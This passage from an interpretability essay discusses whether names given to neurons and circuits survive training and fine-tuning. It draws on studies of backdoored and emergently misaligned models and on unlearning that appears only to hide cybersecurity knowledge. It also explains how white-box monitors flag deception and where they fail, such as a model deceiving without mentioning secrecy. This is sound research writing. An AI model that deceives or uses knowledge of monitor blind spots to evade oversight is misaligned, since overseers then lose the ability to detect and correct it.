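Researchers usually name a part of a network at one checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, describe models as snapshots of a process and point out that many circuit studies examine only one snapshot. Cammarata's example of a neuron that first detected "iy" and later "do it yourself" shows how quickly an accurate name can become outdated during training.

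Fine-tuning may change neurons less. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. Other researchers had trained some of these models to have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Some of the other models showed emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. The comparison also helped them find the neurons behind the trained behaviours.

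If this holds generally, many names will survive fine-tuning, especially those that describe a neuron's effect on the output. For example, suppose a neuron adds pirate slang to the output and is normally active in sea stories. If someone then trains the model to talk like a pirate whenever it sees a code word, the name "pirate slang neuron" would still fit, but "sea story neuron" would not.

Shone and Dunlap also studied models that had gone through "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, and the ones that generalised seemed to work rather like backdoors. Lower accuracy on test questions is therefore evidence that the model no longer answers those questions, but not that the neurons involved have lost the facts.

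Fine-tuning doesn't change a neuron's layer or number, so a name that only lists components still refers to the same ones. If the name also implies a function, a quick first check is to compare the neuron's input and output weights before and after fine-tuning. But a neuron with unchanged weights can still take on a new role if its inputs from earlier layers change or later layers use its output differently. The safest approach is to repeat the experiments that justified the name, which for the name movers are the copying test and path patching.

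Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and others in which high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across checkpoints, although the components that carried them out could change. "The IOI algorithm" could therefore still refer to the same mechanism at a later checkpoint, even if head 9.9 were no longer a name mover.

### What a monitor needs

Some uses of interpretability don't require a true claim about a mechanism. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work and toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from their text. The team therefore wants better "white-box" monitors, which inspect a model's activations.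 Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved as things monitoring should detect. A monitor needs a signal that reliably accompanies the problem, but the signal doesn't have to cause it. Suppose a neuron is active in 95% of deceptive actions and 0.1% of honest ones, and that 1 action in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million actions, a monitor that flags the neuron's activity would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Its usefulness depends on these rates and on how much work it takes to check the alarms, whether or not the neuron helps cause the deception.

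Success at monitoring is weak evidence about mechanisms. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected detected harmful text better than searches based on keywords or similarity, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can outperform the neurons even if no one knows what its signal does inside the model.

Knowing the mechanism becomes more useful when conditions change. A monitor that responds to talk of secrecy may work well until a model deceives someone without mentioning secrecy. Joshi and colleagues see this as the role of causal methods in the pragmatic approach, because these methods can help specify when success on a measurable proxy should carry over to new cases.

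Lindsey's team also investigates why models have misbehaved, which is harder than detecting that they did. To say that part of the context drove a model's decision is to claim that the model would have acted differently without it. Investigators can use a monitor's alarm to decide where to look, but they have to change the context or the activations to test the explanation.

### A circuit claim with its range

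The S-inhibition heads are a good example of how to state a range, because later tests changed their name. Nainani and colleagues dropped the S, for "subject", and called them "Inhibition heads", since these heads can suppress either name when both repeat. A careful claim about them might read:

In OpenAI's released GPT-2 small model, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 help steer the name mover heads' attention away from repeated names. The evidence covers short sentences from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates and two variants in which both names repeat. Researchers used path patching on whole heads and measured attention and the difference between the two names' logits. When both names repeat, the heads can suppress either one, and researchers only partly understand what determines which.

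This claim doesn't cover longer texts, smaller parts of the heads, the probabilities of other words or fine-tuned versions of the model. It also leaves out a faithfulness score, because the original circuit's score ranged from 0.90 to 2.59 on these three types of sentence and the highest scores came from the test procedure. The claim can be extended to emails if someone tests the heads on them and finds that they do the same job. A different result on emails wouldn't change the claim about short sentences.
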